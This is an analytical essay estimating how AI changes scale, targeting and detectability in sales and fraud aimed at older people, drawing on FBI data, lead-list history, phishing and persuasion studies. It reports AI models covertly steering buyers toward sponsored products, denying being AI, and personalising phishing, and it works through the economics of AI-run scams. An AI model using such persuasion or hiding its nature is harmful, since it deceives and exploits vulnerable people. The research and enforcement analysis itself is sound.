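*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* puts losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The Consumer Federation of America uses the same multiple to allow for victims who never complain, but the multiple doesn't correct for people who complained without knowing that AI was involved. The $6.3 billion also overlaps with losses from other kinds of fraud, because the FBI counts AI-related losses within investment fraud, romance scams and its other categories.

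Even a perfect count of AI-related losses would not measure what AI caused. In the example with equally good AI, all 850 sales involve AI, but human staff would have made 650 of them anyway, so only 24% are new. If AI sold half as well, every sale would still involve AI, but there would be fewer sales than before.

### Why the rise in losses is not all due to AI

Winters argues that losses have exploded since generative AI became commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023, though he says AI is not the only cause. The FBI's yearly totals support the second claim more strongly than the first.

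| Year | Losses reported to the FBI, all ages | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Something else was pushing losses up then, and may still be. Cryptocurrency is an obvious candidate. Among people over 60, losses involving cryptocurrency rose by $1.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, more than half of the increase in their total reported losses.

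Older people's reported losses grew by about $2.9 billion in 2025. Even if all the losses in AI-related complaints that year were new, they would account for only 12% of the increase. The true share could be several times higher because many victims can't recognise AI, but nobody has the data to measure it.

Older people's losses grew by 59% in 2025, while losses at all ages grew by 26%. Their complaints about investment fraud rose from 9,448 to 16,926, and the money they lost to it nearly doubled. Investment fraud depends on long conversations, so the effect of cheap AI conversations would probably appear there first. Rising share prices, growing awareness of the FBI's complaint site or better-organised scam compounds could also have produced this pattern.

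### Call volumes and telemarketing jobs

A large increase in automated telephone selling ought to raise call volumes, but no large rise has appeared so far. Americans received between about 50 and 55 billion robocalls a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The 12 months to May 2026 brought 48.9 billion, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. Volume has risen slightly since then, and July's 4.35 billion calls were the most in a year and more than 15% above the low of October 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). YouMail estimated all of these figures by extrapolating from calls to its own users.

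The trend in unwanted calls may have been different. Scam and telemarketing calls averaged 2.56 billion a month from January to September 2025, up 20% from 2024, according to an analysis of YouMail data by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reported by CBS News. Automated texts also rose sharply. YouMail's estimate of scam and telemarketing calls then fell 24% in one month, to 1.92 billion in May 2026, mainly because YouMail changed its method. It had treated the use of thousands of different numbers as a sign of spam until many legitimate callers, such as those sending alerts, began doing the same. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

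Call volumes are a weak test in any case, because machines were dialling and playing recordings long before chatbots could talk, at a cost well below that of an AI conversation. AI replaces the person who speaks to whoever responds, and it could replace many such people without adding any calls. The flat totals do count against the more extreme possibility that new sellers are flooding the telephone network with extra calls.

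Telemarketing employment gives no clearer sign of a change in scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 400,860 telemarketers, almost as many as in 2003, so the national do-not-call registry that opened in 2003 had little immediate effect on jobs. The number then fell by an average of about 8.5% a year until 2023. O*NET gives 67,400 for 2024, and Arizona State University's careers page *Telemarketers* gives 61,560 for 2025. If these two figures are comparable, jobs fell by about 9% in a year, roughly the same pace as before generative AI. The Arizona State page projects a further fall of 16% by 2035, a much slower decline.

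The number of telemarketers could fall without any drop in selling, since in the example contacts rise while staff numbers fall. But if AI were quickly replacing American callers, the decline in their numbers should have sped up by now.

### Documented cases of AI selling to older people

The clearest lawful example is eHealth, an online broker that sells Medicare insurance. According to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*, the company used to hire and train hundreds of agents within weeks for the yearly enrolment period, and callers could still wait for hours. An AI voice agent now asks the opening questions and passes suitable callers to licensed agents. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) reports that 24.8% of the people screened by AI enrolled in a Medicare Advantage plan, compared with 22.3% of those screened by staff.

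That is a ratio of 1.1, in a market made up almost entirely of older buyers. It is better evidence about older people than any of the trials described earlier, but eHealth doesn't say how it assigned callers to AI or staff, and it has an interest in a good result. The difference may only reflect shorter waits for callers who reached AI. The callers had also phoned the company themselves, and a licensed person completed each sale. The figures show that AI can take over screening without losing sales, but they provide little evidence about cold calls.

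Another Medicare broker, MyPlanAdvocate, uses AI similarly. According to ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice agent, the way MyPlanAdvocate rewarded its human screeners had sometimes led them to transfer unqualified callers to licensed agents. The AI earns no commission, so it wasted less of the licensed agents' time. A seller could also instruct it to screen for something less benign, such as loneliness or savings.

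The documented abuses mostly involve AI that produces advertisements or imitates someone. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), a lawyer's evidence to the Senate committee, cites a New York Times report on hundreds of AI-generated doctors and wellness influencers who promote supplements on social media, many apparently aimed at older women. Other AI-generated figures have advertised dental plans and Medicare-related offers. Because these videos replace actors and film crews, they make it cheaper to find buyers but don't change the cost of talking to them.

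The Senate committee describes individual victims. Steve Beauchamp, 82, lost more than $690,000 within weeks of seeing a fake video in which Elon Musk recommended an investment. Sharon Brightwell, also 82, handed over $15,000 in cash after hearing a cloned voice that she took for her daughter's. The committee doesn't describe an AI running the whole conversation or closing the sale in either case, and a courier collected the money from Brightwell's home.

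### How far growth could go

Cheap conversations, repeated contact and new sellers all suggest a large effect, and AI's costs are still falling. Ferraro cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Losses reported to the FBI have grown by about 29% a year since 2023, slightly below the 32% that Deloitte forecast. This is weak support for the forecast, because losses were growing even faster before ChatGPT existed.

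The cost of names could prevent any growth in contacts. At $1 a name, Group C becomes unprofitable even for AI that sells as well as people, so the seller would contact the same 100,000 people as before. Group C is worth contacting only if names cost less than about 44 cents each. Sellers with their own customer lists, or with free ways to reach strangers on social media, therefore have the most to gain.

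The need to collect payment also limits scale. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams that sent couriers to collect cash or gold, with losses of $312 million, or $430,000 per complaint. Someone has to travel to the victim for each collection, and AI doesn't make that cheaper. Lawful sellers also have to deliver something, and insurance brokers need licensed staff. A seller whose couriers or closers are fully occupied could use AI to choose better prospects, but not to make many more sales.

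Attention is the hardest limit to measure. Robocalls already average around 200 a year for each American adult, and telemarketers are struggling to reach wary consumers as telephone companies block more calls, according to Vertical IQ's industry summary *Telemarketing Bureaus*. An older person can ignore ten messages as easily as two, but someone who is lonely and enjoys the conversation may not want to. An AI with time to talk would have an advantage with such people that the averages don't show.

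The limits on payment and attention seem more likely to hold for short sales pitches than for long relationships, because a stranger's fifth message of the day is easy to delete. Gould found that repeat customers are worth more to a seller, and they are harder to win through volume alone.

### A range for the change in scale

The table applies the low, middle and high ratios of AI to human sales from the previous section to the four groups. In every row the seller uses AI for everyone it contacts.

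| Case | Text chats: contacts | Text chats: sales | Telephone: contacts | Telephone: sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 100,000 | 650 | 100,000 | 650 |
| Low (AI sells 0.5 times as well) | 500,000 | 425 | 100,000 | 325 |
| Middle (0.8) | 500,000 | 680 | 100,000 | 520 |
| High (1.5) | 1,000,000 | 1,312 | 500,000 | 1,275 |

A reasonable estimate is that a seller who uses text will make five to ten times as many contacts, with sales anywhere from a third lower to twice as high. The middle estimate is a 5% rise in sales. Telephone sellers probably won't make more contacts unless AI sells better than people, and their sales could fall by half.

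Not every seller will switch to AI at once. If a third of text selling moved to AI, total contacts would rise to between 2.3 and 4 times their present level, and sales would change by between −12% and +34%. The middle estimate is a sales increase of under 2%, which would be too small to detect in complaint data that already vary by tens of percentage points from year to year.

All of these figures assume a $1,000 margin, free names, one contact per person, no expected penalties, and that people keep answering at the same rate. Contacts would grow less if sellers had to pay for names or faced real penalties, while repeated contact could double sales. The range doesn't cover weeks of trust-building, which could push sales well past the high case if it made older people even three times as likely to buy.

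## Estimating the change in targeting

The estimates of scale assumed that a seller can tell the four groups of older people apart before contacting anyone. Sellers have usually bought lead lists to do this, because paying callers to contact strangers at random cost too much.

### What lead lists contained and what they cost

The cheapest lists picked out people by age, illness or interests. In May 2007 the New York Times reported that infoUSA, a data company in Omaha, had offered several lists of older people. "Elderly Opportunity Seekers" held the names of 3.3 million people who hoped to earn money, and "Suffering Seniors" covered 4.7 million people with Alzheimer's disease or cancer. "Oldies but Goodies", a list of half a million gamblers aged over 55, cost 8.5 cents a name, or $42,500 in total. The people on one list were described as gullible.

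Chief Marketer's *InfoUSA Challenges New York Times Facts in Scam Artists Story* gives these details and the company's reply. InfoUSA denied ever calling anyone gullible and said it did not compile lists with those titles. But it acknowledged that a small list brokerage it had acquired once served customers who wanted older people interested in sweepstakes and gaming, and said it had left that business because of an investigation in Iowa. According to the Times, some of the firms that rented infoUSA's lists between 2001 and 2004 had been sued or shut down for deception by the authorities. *Markey Asks Federal Trade Commission for Answers*, a response to the Times report from Congressman Edward Markey's office, says criminals used the lists to trick older people into revealing their bank details.

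Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told a Senate committee about similar lists, including lists of older people with dementia and of "eager senior buyers" (Dixon, 2013, *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers?*). Brokers built their lists from purchases, sweepstakes entries, donations and public records, and one list of older people came from warranty cards. Even a list of rape victims cost only 7.9 cents a name.

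These lists were still on sale recently. Datamasters, a Texas data broker, held addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses for 435,245 people with Alzheimer's disease, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. It also resold "Senior Lists" in 2024, and lists based on grocery shopping and banking activity, according to Carmichael Times' *Marketing Firm Fined for Selling Health Data* (2026). Under a settlement with California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), the company had to stop selling health lists of Californians.

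In Gould's time, the names of people who had already responded to an offer cost more, from about $1 for a prize entrant to as much as $20 for a past buyer. Some operators took money from people who responded and then sold their names. Iowa's attorney general alleged that one direct-mail operator persuaded many older people to pay $20 to claim prizes that didn't exist, then sold lists of those who had responded, according to Legal Newsline's *Iowa AG files suit over sweepstakes scam*.

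### Why a fraudster might prefer an implausible story

A seller without a good list can let people sort themselves by whether they respond. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this idea to explain emails that offer a share of a West African fortune. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so a fraudster who wanted as many replies as possible would have chosen somewhere else.

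Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that a fraudster's main expense is the long correspondence that follows each reply, since sending the first email costs almost nothing. People who reply and later back out use up that labour and send no money. An absurd story deters most of them from replying. A more believable one would bring more replies and even more victims, but the fraudster would earn less because the doubters would take up too much time.

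Let *G* be the net gain from a victim, *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay, and *d* the share of people who would pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). Since *G* is the margin minus the cost of the contact, *G* + *C* equals the margin, and this threshold is the same as the break-even rate used earlier, *c*/*m*.

If *d* is too low, the fraudster has to rank people by how likely they seem to pay and stop partway down the ranking. Suppose the gain is nine times the cost, and the ranking puts a random victim above a random non-victim 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the fraudster does best by pursuing about 25% of people, which catches 82% of the potential victims. If only one in 100 would pay, the fraudster does best by pursuing 1.6% of people, which catches 34% of them. The number of victims caught therefore falls by a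 factor of 24 when potential victims become ten times rarer.

Herley offers no evidence about what the scammers intended or how replies change with the story, and the scammers may have copied each other. But his account fits how people behave when labour is expensive. Staff in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied also dropped people who seemed doubtful.

Cheap follow-up reverses the result. In the hypothetical example below, each victim pays $1,000. Following up on a reply takes a week of chatting, which, as given earlier, costs $106 with human staff and $2 with the tuned AI model.

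| | Implausible story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 50 |
| Profit with human staff | $9,400 | −$162,000 |
| Profit with AI | $19,800 | $46,000 |

The plausible story earns more whenever following up a reply costs less than about $16. A fraudster who uses AI therefore has little reason to discourage doubters from replying, and older people who would have dismissed the Nigerian email could receive a much more believable story.

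Herley also suggested flooding fraudsters with decoys, people or programs that reply but never pay, so that they spend money following up on these replies. In this example, 89 decoys would eliminate the profit of the fraudster with human staff and an implausible story, but it would take 23,000 to do the same to the fraudster with AI and a plausible story. Decoys run by AI would also be cheap, so the tactic might still work, but it would need far more of them.

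### What a perfect lead list is worth

In the example of one million older people, 875 (0.0875%) would buy if a seller contacted everyone. That rate is well below the human seller's break-even rate of 0.34% and well above the AI seller's rate of 0.006%. A seller with human staff would lose $2.5 million by contacting everyone, so it would not sell at all without a list that correctly gives each person's group. With the list, it would contact only Groups A and B and earn $310,000. The AI seller would earn $815,000 by contacting everyone and $820,000 with the list, which would let it skip 500,000 conversations with Group D.

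| Seller | Profit from contacting everyone | Profit with the list | Value of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chat, $3.40 | −$2,525,000 | $310,000 | $310,000 |
| Human telephone call, $4.57 | −$3,695,000 | $193,000 | $193,000 |
| AI telephone call, $0.52 | $355,000 | $598,000 | $243,000 |
| Frontier model chat, $0.14 | $735,000 | $780,000 | $45,000 |
| Tuned model chat, $0.06 | $815,000 | $820,000 | $5,000 |

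The list loses its value only for sellers who use text. An AI telephone seller could call everyone and still make a profit overall, but it would lose $243,000 on Groups C and D, so the list is worth more to it than to a telephone room with human callers. Expected penalties also raise the list's value. If a small chance of a fine added 50 cents to the cost of each contact, as in the earlier example, the list's value to a seller using the cheapest chat would rise from $5,000 to $279,000.

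Real lists are imperfect, but Herley's ranking model leads to much the same conclusion. With a ranking that is right 90% of the time, a seller with human staff would earn the most, about $324,000, by contacting about 5% of the million people. The seller with the tuned model would earn the most by contacting 72%, but only about $10,000 more than by contacting everyone.

Sellers who use cheap AI still need contact details, so they still have a use for list brokers. The most a seller should pay for a name is the expected margin minus the cost of the contact. For someone in Group B, that is $1.60 with human staff and $4.94 with the tuned model. A seller with human staff would lose money on Group C's names even if they were free, while an AI seller could pay up to 44 cents each. At infoUSA's 2007 price of 8.5 cents, the AI seller could buy all 400,000 names for $34,000 and still make $142,000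 from them. AI sellers could therefore buy big, crude lists that were useless to a telephone room.

### Whether personal details make a message work better

A seller who can afford to contact everyone still has to decide what to say to each person. The best evidence on this comes from phishing, in which a sender uses email to get someone to click a harmful link or hand over information. Researchers can send harmless versions and count the clicks.

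*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports the largest test, which involved 7,741 staff at a German university, who knew that security training was under way. The link was clicked by 3.9% of people sent a generic email, 10.0% of those sent one personalised by AI, and 24.2% of those sent one personalised by a researcher. The AI system searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a short profile from what it found and composed an email to match, at a cost of about $0.03 per email. The researcher spent seven minutes on each person, five reading and two writing.

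The rise from 3.9% to 10.0% probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information about them online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online, and about 5.9% of them clicked. Counting only delivered emails, the rate for AI-personalised ones was 10.4%, or about 1.8 times as high. There were only about 34 clicks in the comparison group, so the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 2.5. Czybik and colleagues put the increase at 2.74 times, and a summary by their research institute, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, gives 2.4.

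More information did not produce better emails. Among people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the AI's emails, compared with 12.7% of those with the shortest and 12.1% of those in between. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the others, which suggests that they weren't simply more careful. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and kept less closely to the concrete details. A better model might not have this problem. The system used small models that could run on the researchers' own hardware, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial.

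An earlier and much smaller experiment seemed to show that AI had already caught up with experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, emailed 101 people recruited around universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam and 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself. The AI's profiles of recipients were accurate in 88% of cases.

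The AI wrote to each person about their own projects and interests. The experts sent all 25 people in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the study's 2024 preprint. In this study, then, detailed personalisation by AI matched a well-aimed group email by experts. This doesn't conflict with the German finding that a person who researched each recipient did much better than AI, though the German study used weaker models. With about 25 people per group, the study could also have missed a large difference.

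The accuracy of personal details seems to matter at least as much as their amount. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using one of four levels of information about the recipient. The lowest level used only the workplace, and the highest added a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised ratings of how convincing the email was by 2.4 points out of 100 and increased by 28% the odds that people said they would click. Details that matched someone's job and routine helped, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that arrived through an unexpected channel.

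This suggests that a broker's list could hurt a sales pitch as well as help it, since a caller who opens with the wrong illness loses the sale. Retired people may also have less information about themselves online than university staff, in which case sellers would depend more on brokers for personal details.

### What personalisation is worth to a seller

In the four-group example, suppose personalisation adds three cents to the cost of a six-cent chat and raises sales 1.8-fold, the same as the increase in clicks. The AI seller would make 1,530 sales in Groups A, B and C instead of 850, and its profit would rise by $665,000, over 100 times what it gains from knowing whom to leave out.

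Sales would probably rise by much less than clicks, because someone drawn in by a familiar name can still refuse to pay. But if personalisation raised sales by only 8%, the seller would still gain $53,000, and a rise of a little under 2% would cover the cost of personalisation. No published test measures the effect of personal details on purchases by older people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

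Researching buyers individually was already worth the cost for the likeliest ones, and telephone rooms did it with their open sheets. It was too expensive for everyone else. At the telemarketing labour cost used earlier, seven minutes of research on each of the 400,000 people in Group C would cost about $1 million, but the group would bring in only $800,000 even if the research quadrupled its purchases. AI could do a cruder version for $12,000. It could therefore change targeting mainly by sending personalised pitches to people who used to receive a standard pitch or none.

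### What a conversation can reveal

An AI seller may not need to buy personal details, because people reveal them in conversation. The openers in American telephone rooms filled in their open sheets this way. A lonely person may keep a call going or mention that nobody visits. A confused person may ask the same question again or forget what they have agreed to, and people reveal wealth when they talk about a paid-off house or a pension. Brokers sold lists of people with dementia, but loneliness shows up much less in purchase records. Credit Slips' *Targeting the Elderly* (2007), a comment on the infoUSA reports, listed loneliness among the things that made older people ideal targets.

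This information is most useful where a person still closes the sale. In the earlier example, a closer who sells to one prospect in five costs $250 per sale. If the AI's questions screen prospects so that one in three buys, the cost falls to $150 per sale, and the closer can make 667 sales a year instead of 400. The wasted labour that Herley describes is then the closer's time rather than time spent on correspondence, and a cheap AI conversation can screen out unlikely buyers, as the absurd email used to.

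Voice agents at eHealth and MyPlanAdvocate screened callers at least as well as staff did, which is good evidence that AI can collect facts by asking for them. But those callers knew what they wanted, and the questions were about whether they qualified for a plan.

It is still conjecture that AI sellers can recognise loneliness or confusion that nobody has mentioned and use it to sell more, and none of the sales and phishing experiments described so far measured this. It seems plausible, since the AI in Heiding and colleagues' study could assemble an accurate profile from scattered text, and a long conversation contains far more about someone than most web pages do. But the signs are ambiguous. A person who repeats a question may have a bad line or poor hearing, and one who talks for an hour may enjoy wasting a salesperson's time. The German results also show that an AI system with more information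 about someone can use it badly.

If a company tunes an AI sales agent on conversations that ended in a sale, including sales to confused people, the agent might learn to press harder when a customer seems confused. This could happen without anyone instructing it to look for signs of confusion. This is conjecture, but a regulator could test it fairly cheaply. Actors could play the same customer twice, once with signs of memory loss and once without, and the regulator could compare what the AI offers and how often it asks for a decision. An honest insurer could run the same test on its own agent, and could set the agent to pause the sale and bring in a person when those signs appear.

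## Estimating the change in detectability

Before testing a sales agent with actors, a regulator has to know which seller to test. Usually someone has to notice that something was wrong with a sale and report it, and an investigator then has to prove it. Detectability covers both steps. AI may make abuse harder to notice but, if the records survive, easier to prove.

Detectability affects the cost estimate through the expected penalty. In the earlier example, a one in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 fine adds 50 cents to the cost of a six-cent AI chat and raises the break-even rate to 0.056%. Group C, where 0.05% of people buy, is then not worth contacting. If only one contact in 50,000 leads to a fine, the break-even rate is 0.016% and the seller contacts all 400,000 people in the group.

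An abusive sale can come to light through the buyer, the people around them, the authorities, or the companies whose services the sale relies on, such as banks, telephone carriers and AI providers.

### Whether buyers notice the selling

Guests at a seminar or on a coach trip could usually tell by the end of the day that someone was selling to them, whatever the invitation had promised. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not realise that any selling is going on.

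In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how often people notice AI persuasion. They ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 books with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The others chatted with one of five AI models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. The chat had four versions. In one, sponsored books came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three also warned participants and labelled the sponsored books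 "Sponsored", and another told the model to hide its intent.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

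People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chat format alone therefore made little difference, and the instruction to persuade made a large one. The five models did not differ significantly.

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuading chat reported any steering, but those who did identified the right books 80% of the time. The low scores therefore come mostly from people who noticed nothing.

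The label did little to protect people. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the two figures come from separate experiments run about two weeks apart, so the comparison is less reliable. The 35.1% score may understate how many people saw the labels, because some who saw them may not have considered an openly labelled book a sign of bias.

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 41 points above chance when the model persuaded freely and 21 points above chance when it concealed its intent. A seller who wants to go unnoticed may therefore have to give up about half the benefit, at least with these models.

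The models relied heavily on playing down other books, either by attaching caveats or by describing them flatly. The conversations where they did this most were the most likely to end with the buyer choosing a sponsored book. They rarely made up facts. This makes enforcement harder, because a buyer or regulator can check a false statement but may never learn what the seller left out.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuading chats, compared with 1 point on the search page. Most people who had kept a book they were steered towards still wanted it, so few would have had reason to complain.

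Choosing a free book is a poor proxy for buying an annuity. Someone spending $50,000 has more reason to look closely and to ask a relative, but an annuity seller would also have weeks to build trust, while this experiment covered a single session. The experiment shows that people can miss steering in a text chat even when they have no reason to trust that particular seller, but it doesn't show how often older people would miss it when making a large purchase.

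### Whether older people recognise an AI voice

A buyer who realises that a caller is a machine is less likely to buy, as happened in the loan-renewal experiment. But the buyer can't tell from an AI voice alone whether a call is abusive, because lawful companies such as eHealth use AI voices too.

People are only a little better than chance at telling recordings of cloned voices from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played clips of both to 300 listeners, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, so clones might be easier to detect in a real sales call.

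*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls about banking, tax, lotteries and prizes and judged whether each voice was human or AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and were often confident when wrong. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The test used only two human speakers and two AI voices, and most listeners mistook the majority of the human recordings for AI, so those particular speakers may explain much of the result.

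Results for live conversation have been very different. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reports on video calls between 200 people and AI agents instructed to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of the people said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to AI, and only 1% said they never had. The question revealed that the other party was AI, so some may have exaggerated how quickly they knew. Many also relied on the agent's face and movements, which they could not have seen on a telephone call. The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation. Newer voice systems respond faster, so that clue is likely to disappear.

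The evidence on age is mixed. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) compared people aged 22 to 38 with people aged 54 to 79 and found that the older group was worse at telling AI speech from human speech. Removing the high-pitched sounds that older people often can't hear did not explain the gap. In a second experiment, people who were better at hearing emotion in a voice were also better at recognising AI. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reports that, among German speakers up to age 64, older participants also detected AI audio less often.

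The voice-clone study, by contrast, found no significant effect of the listener's age. Its listeners averaged 35, so it included few people over 60 and provides little evidence about people over 80. Its voices were also more advanced than the ones Herrmann and Cui used. The age gap may shrink as voices improve because younger people lose their advantage, which would fit both results. Herrmann and Cui also excluded people who wore hearing aids or had a history of neurological disease, so their study probably understates how hard it is for the frailest buyers to detect AI voices.

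Training may not help people much in detecting AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests but does not show that people who know a speaker well might do better than strangers. Sharon Brightwell, a victim in the Senate committee's report, mistook a cloned voice for her daughter's.

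### Relatives, bystanders and people who refuse

A sales seminar had dozens of guests, any of whom could complain about what the host told the others. Toyota Shoji's salespeople spent hours in customers' homes, where a relative might walk in. A text chat on a phone has no such witnesses, but it leaves messages that a son or daughter can read later, whereas a home visit left only paperwork. Telephone sales rooms already sold in private, so replacing their callers with AI does little to change the chance that a bystander will notice.

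Losing bystanders would matter most for people aged 80 and over, because relatives and other third parties file about 16% of fraud reports about them.

People who refuse to buy file more reports than buyers do, and cheap AI leads to many more refusals. In the four-group example, a seller with human staff makes 650 sales. If 2% of the buyers complain, as in the FTC's cases with small losses, that is 13 complaints. About 74% of older people's fraud reports come from people who lost nothing, so there would be another 37 reports from people who refused, or 50 in all. An AI seller that persuades equally well makes 850 sales but contacts five times as many people. At the same reporting rates, it would generate 17 complaints from buyers and about 186 from people who refused, or 203 in all.

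AI could therefore make each person much less likely to report, or make each report much harder to trace, without reducing the number of useful reports about this seller. If 203 reports are possible and a quarter of them reach the authorities in traceable form, the authorities have about 50, the same as before. If the share falls below a quarter, the AI seller becomes harder to catch than the one with human staff.

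This estimate applies only to fraud by text. In the example, an AI telephone seller contacts the same 100,000 people as before, so any fall in reporting makes the seller harder to detect. Extra contacts do even less to expose lawful but unsuitable sales, because someone who turns down an annuity usually has nothing to report.

### Staff as witnesses

Much of what investigators know about telephone rooms, home visits and scam compounds comes from people who worked in them. Gould explained his business to senators, and former sales staff described Toyota Shoji's methods in court. Gressel and colleagues used floor plans drawn by survivors to work out how one scam division split up its work.

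Suppose each member of staff has a 5% chance of talking to the authorities, independently of the others. With 30 people, the size of Gould's operation, the chance that at least one talks is 79%. With three people, it is 14%. A 300-person scam division that automated the 87% of jobs in first contact and trust-building would still employ 39 people, and the chance that at least one talks would be about 86%. Small sellers therefore gain the most secrecy from replacing staff with AI.

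The 5% is a guess. The people left in a large operation would probably be less willing to talk, because they would be senior staff with more to lose from an investigation. Most of the insiders who spoke to the compound researchers were low-level workers.

AI also removes much of scammers' need for buildings full of workers, which police can raid. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. If software does the same work, the operation still leaves behind accounts with AI providers, telephone carriers and payment companies. Those accounts may hold better evidence than a building, but investigators have to know which company to ask, and the accounts may be in another country or under a false name.

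### What automated tools catch

Companies that carry sales messages can scan far more of them than people can read, but many existing tools aren't built to detect scams. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, and the filters flagged none of them. These filters mainly detect content such as hate, threats and sexual material, while a scammer building trust sends friendly messages that are individually harmless. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool built to recognise scams would do. The researchers also found that models from every major provider they tested would deny being AI, even when asked to disclose it.

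Phishing emails are easier to catch than friendly small talk because the suspicious request is usually in the message itself. Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails and tried language models as detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right well over 90% of the time, with few false alarms. A language model that read a whole sales conversation, including the request for money, might also do much better than the filters did on small talk.

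Other tools are designed to detect AI speakers. In the video-call study, Barrington and colleagues tested detectors on the transcripts, audio and video. They reported each tool's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss AI as often as it wrongly flags people. The best text detector had a rate of 8% on calls made with one commercial system and 23% on calls made with another. The best rate was 23% for audio and 33% for video, and several tools did no better than chance.

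Even the 8% tool would be hard to use on ordinary calls. Suppose one call in 100 uses AI. Out of 10,000 calls, the tool would correctly flag 92 of the 100 AI calls and wrongly flag 792 calls between people, so only about one flagged call in ten would involve AI. Many of those AI calls would be lawful. Such a detector is more useful for checking a call that someone has already complained about.

### Shared scripts and stored instructions

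According to the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), telemarketing investigators mainly struggle to identify the seller, obtain the call records, and connect those records to what the caller said. Sellers can display a false number and call from abroad. By the time investigators have traced a call through several telephone companies, the one that held the records may have deleted them.

When a telephone room used a shared script, its victims described similar pitches, and investigators could match their accounts to tapes or seized papers. AI can write a different conversation for each person, so two victims of one seller may describe calls that have little in common. Investigators could still compare the product, the payment details and the telephone records.

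However, human callers did not follow scripts exactly. A trade group for companies that contact customers told the FTC that its members could not link particular scripts to particular calls because well-trained telemarketers depart from their scripts. Gould's callers also departed from a script that Nevada officials had approved. An owner in his position could blame the callers for anything false they said.

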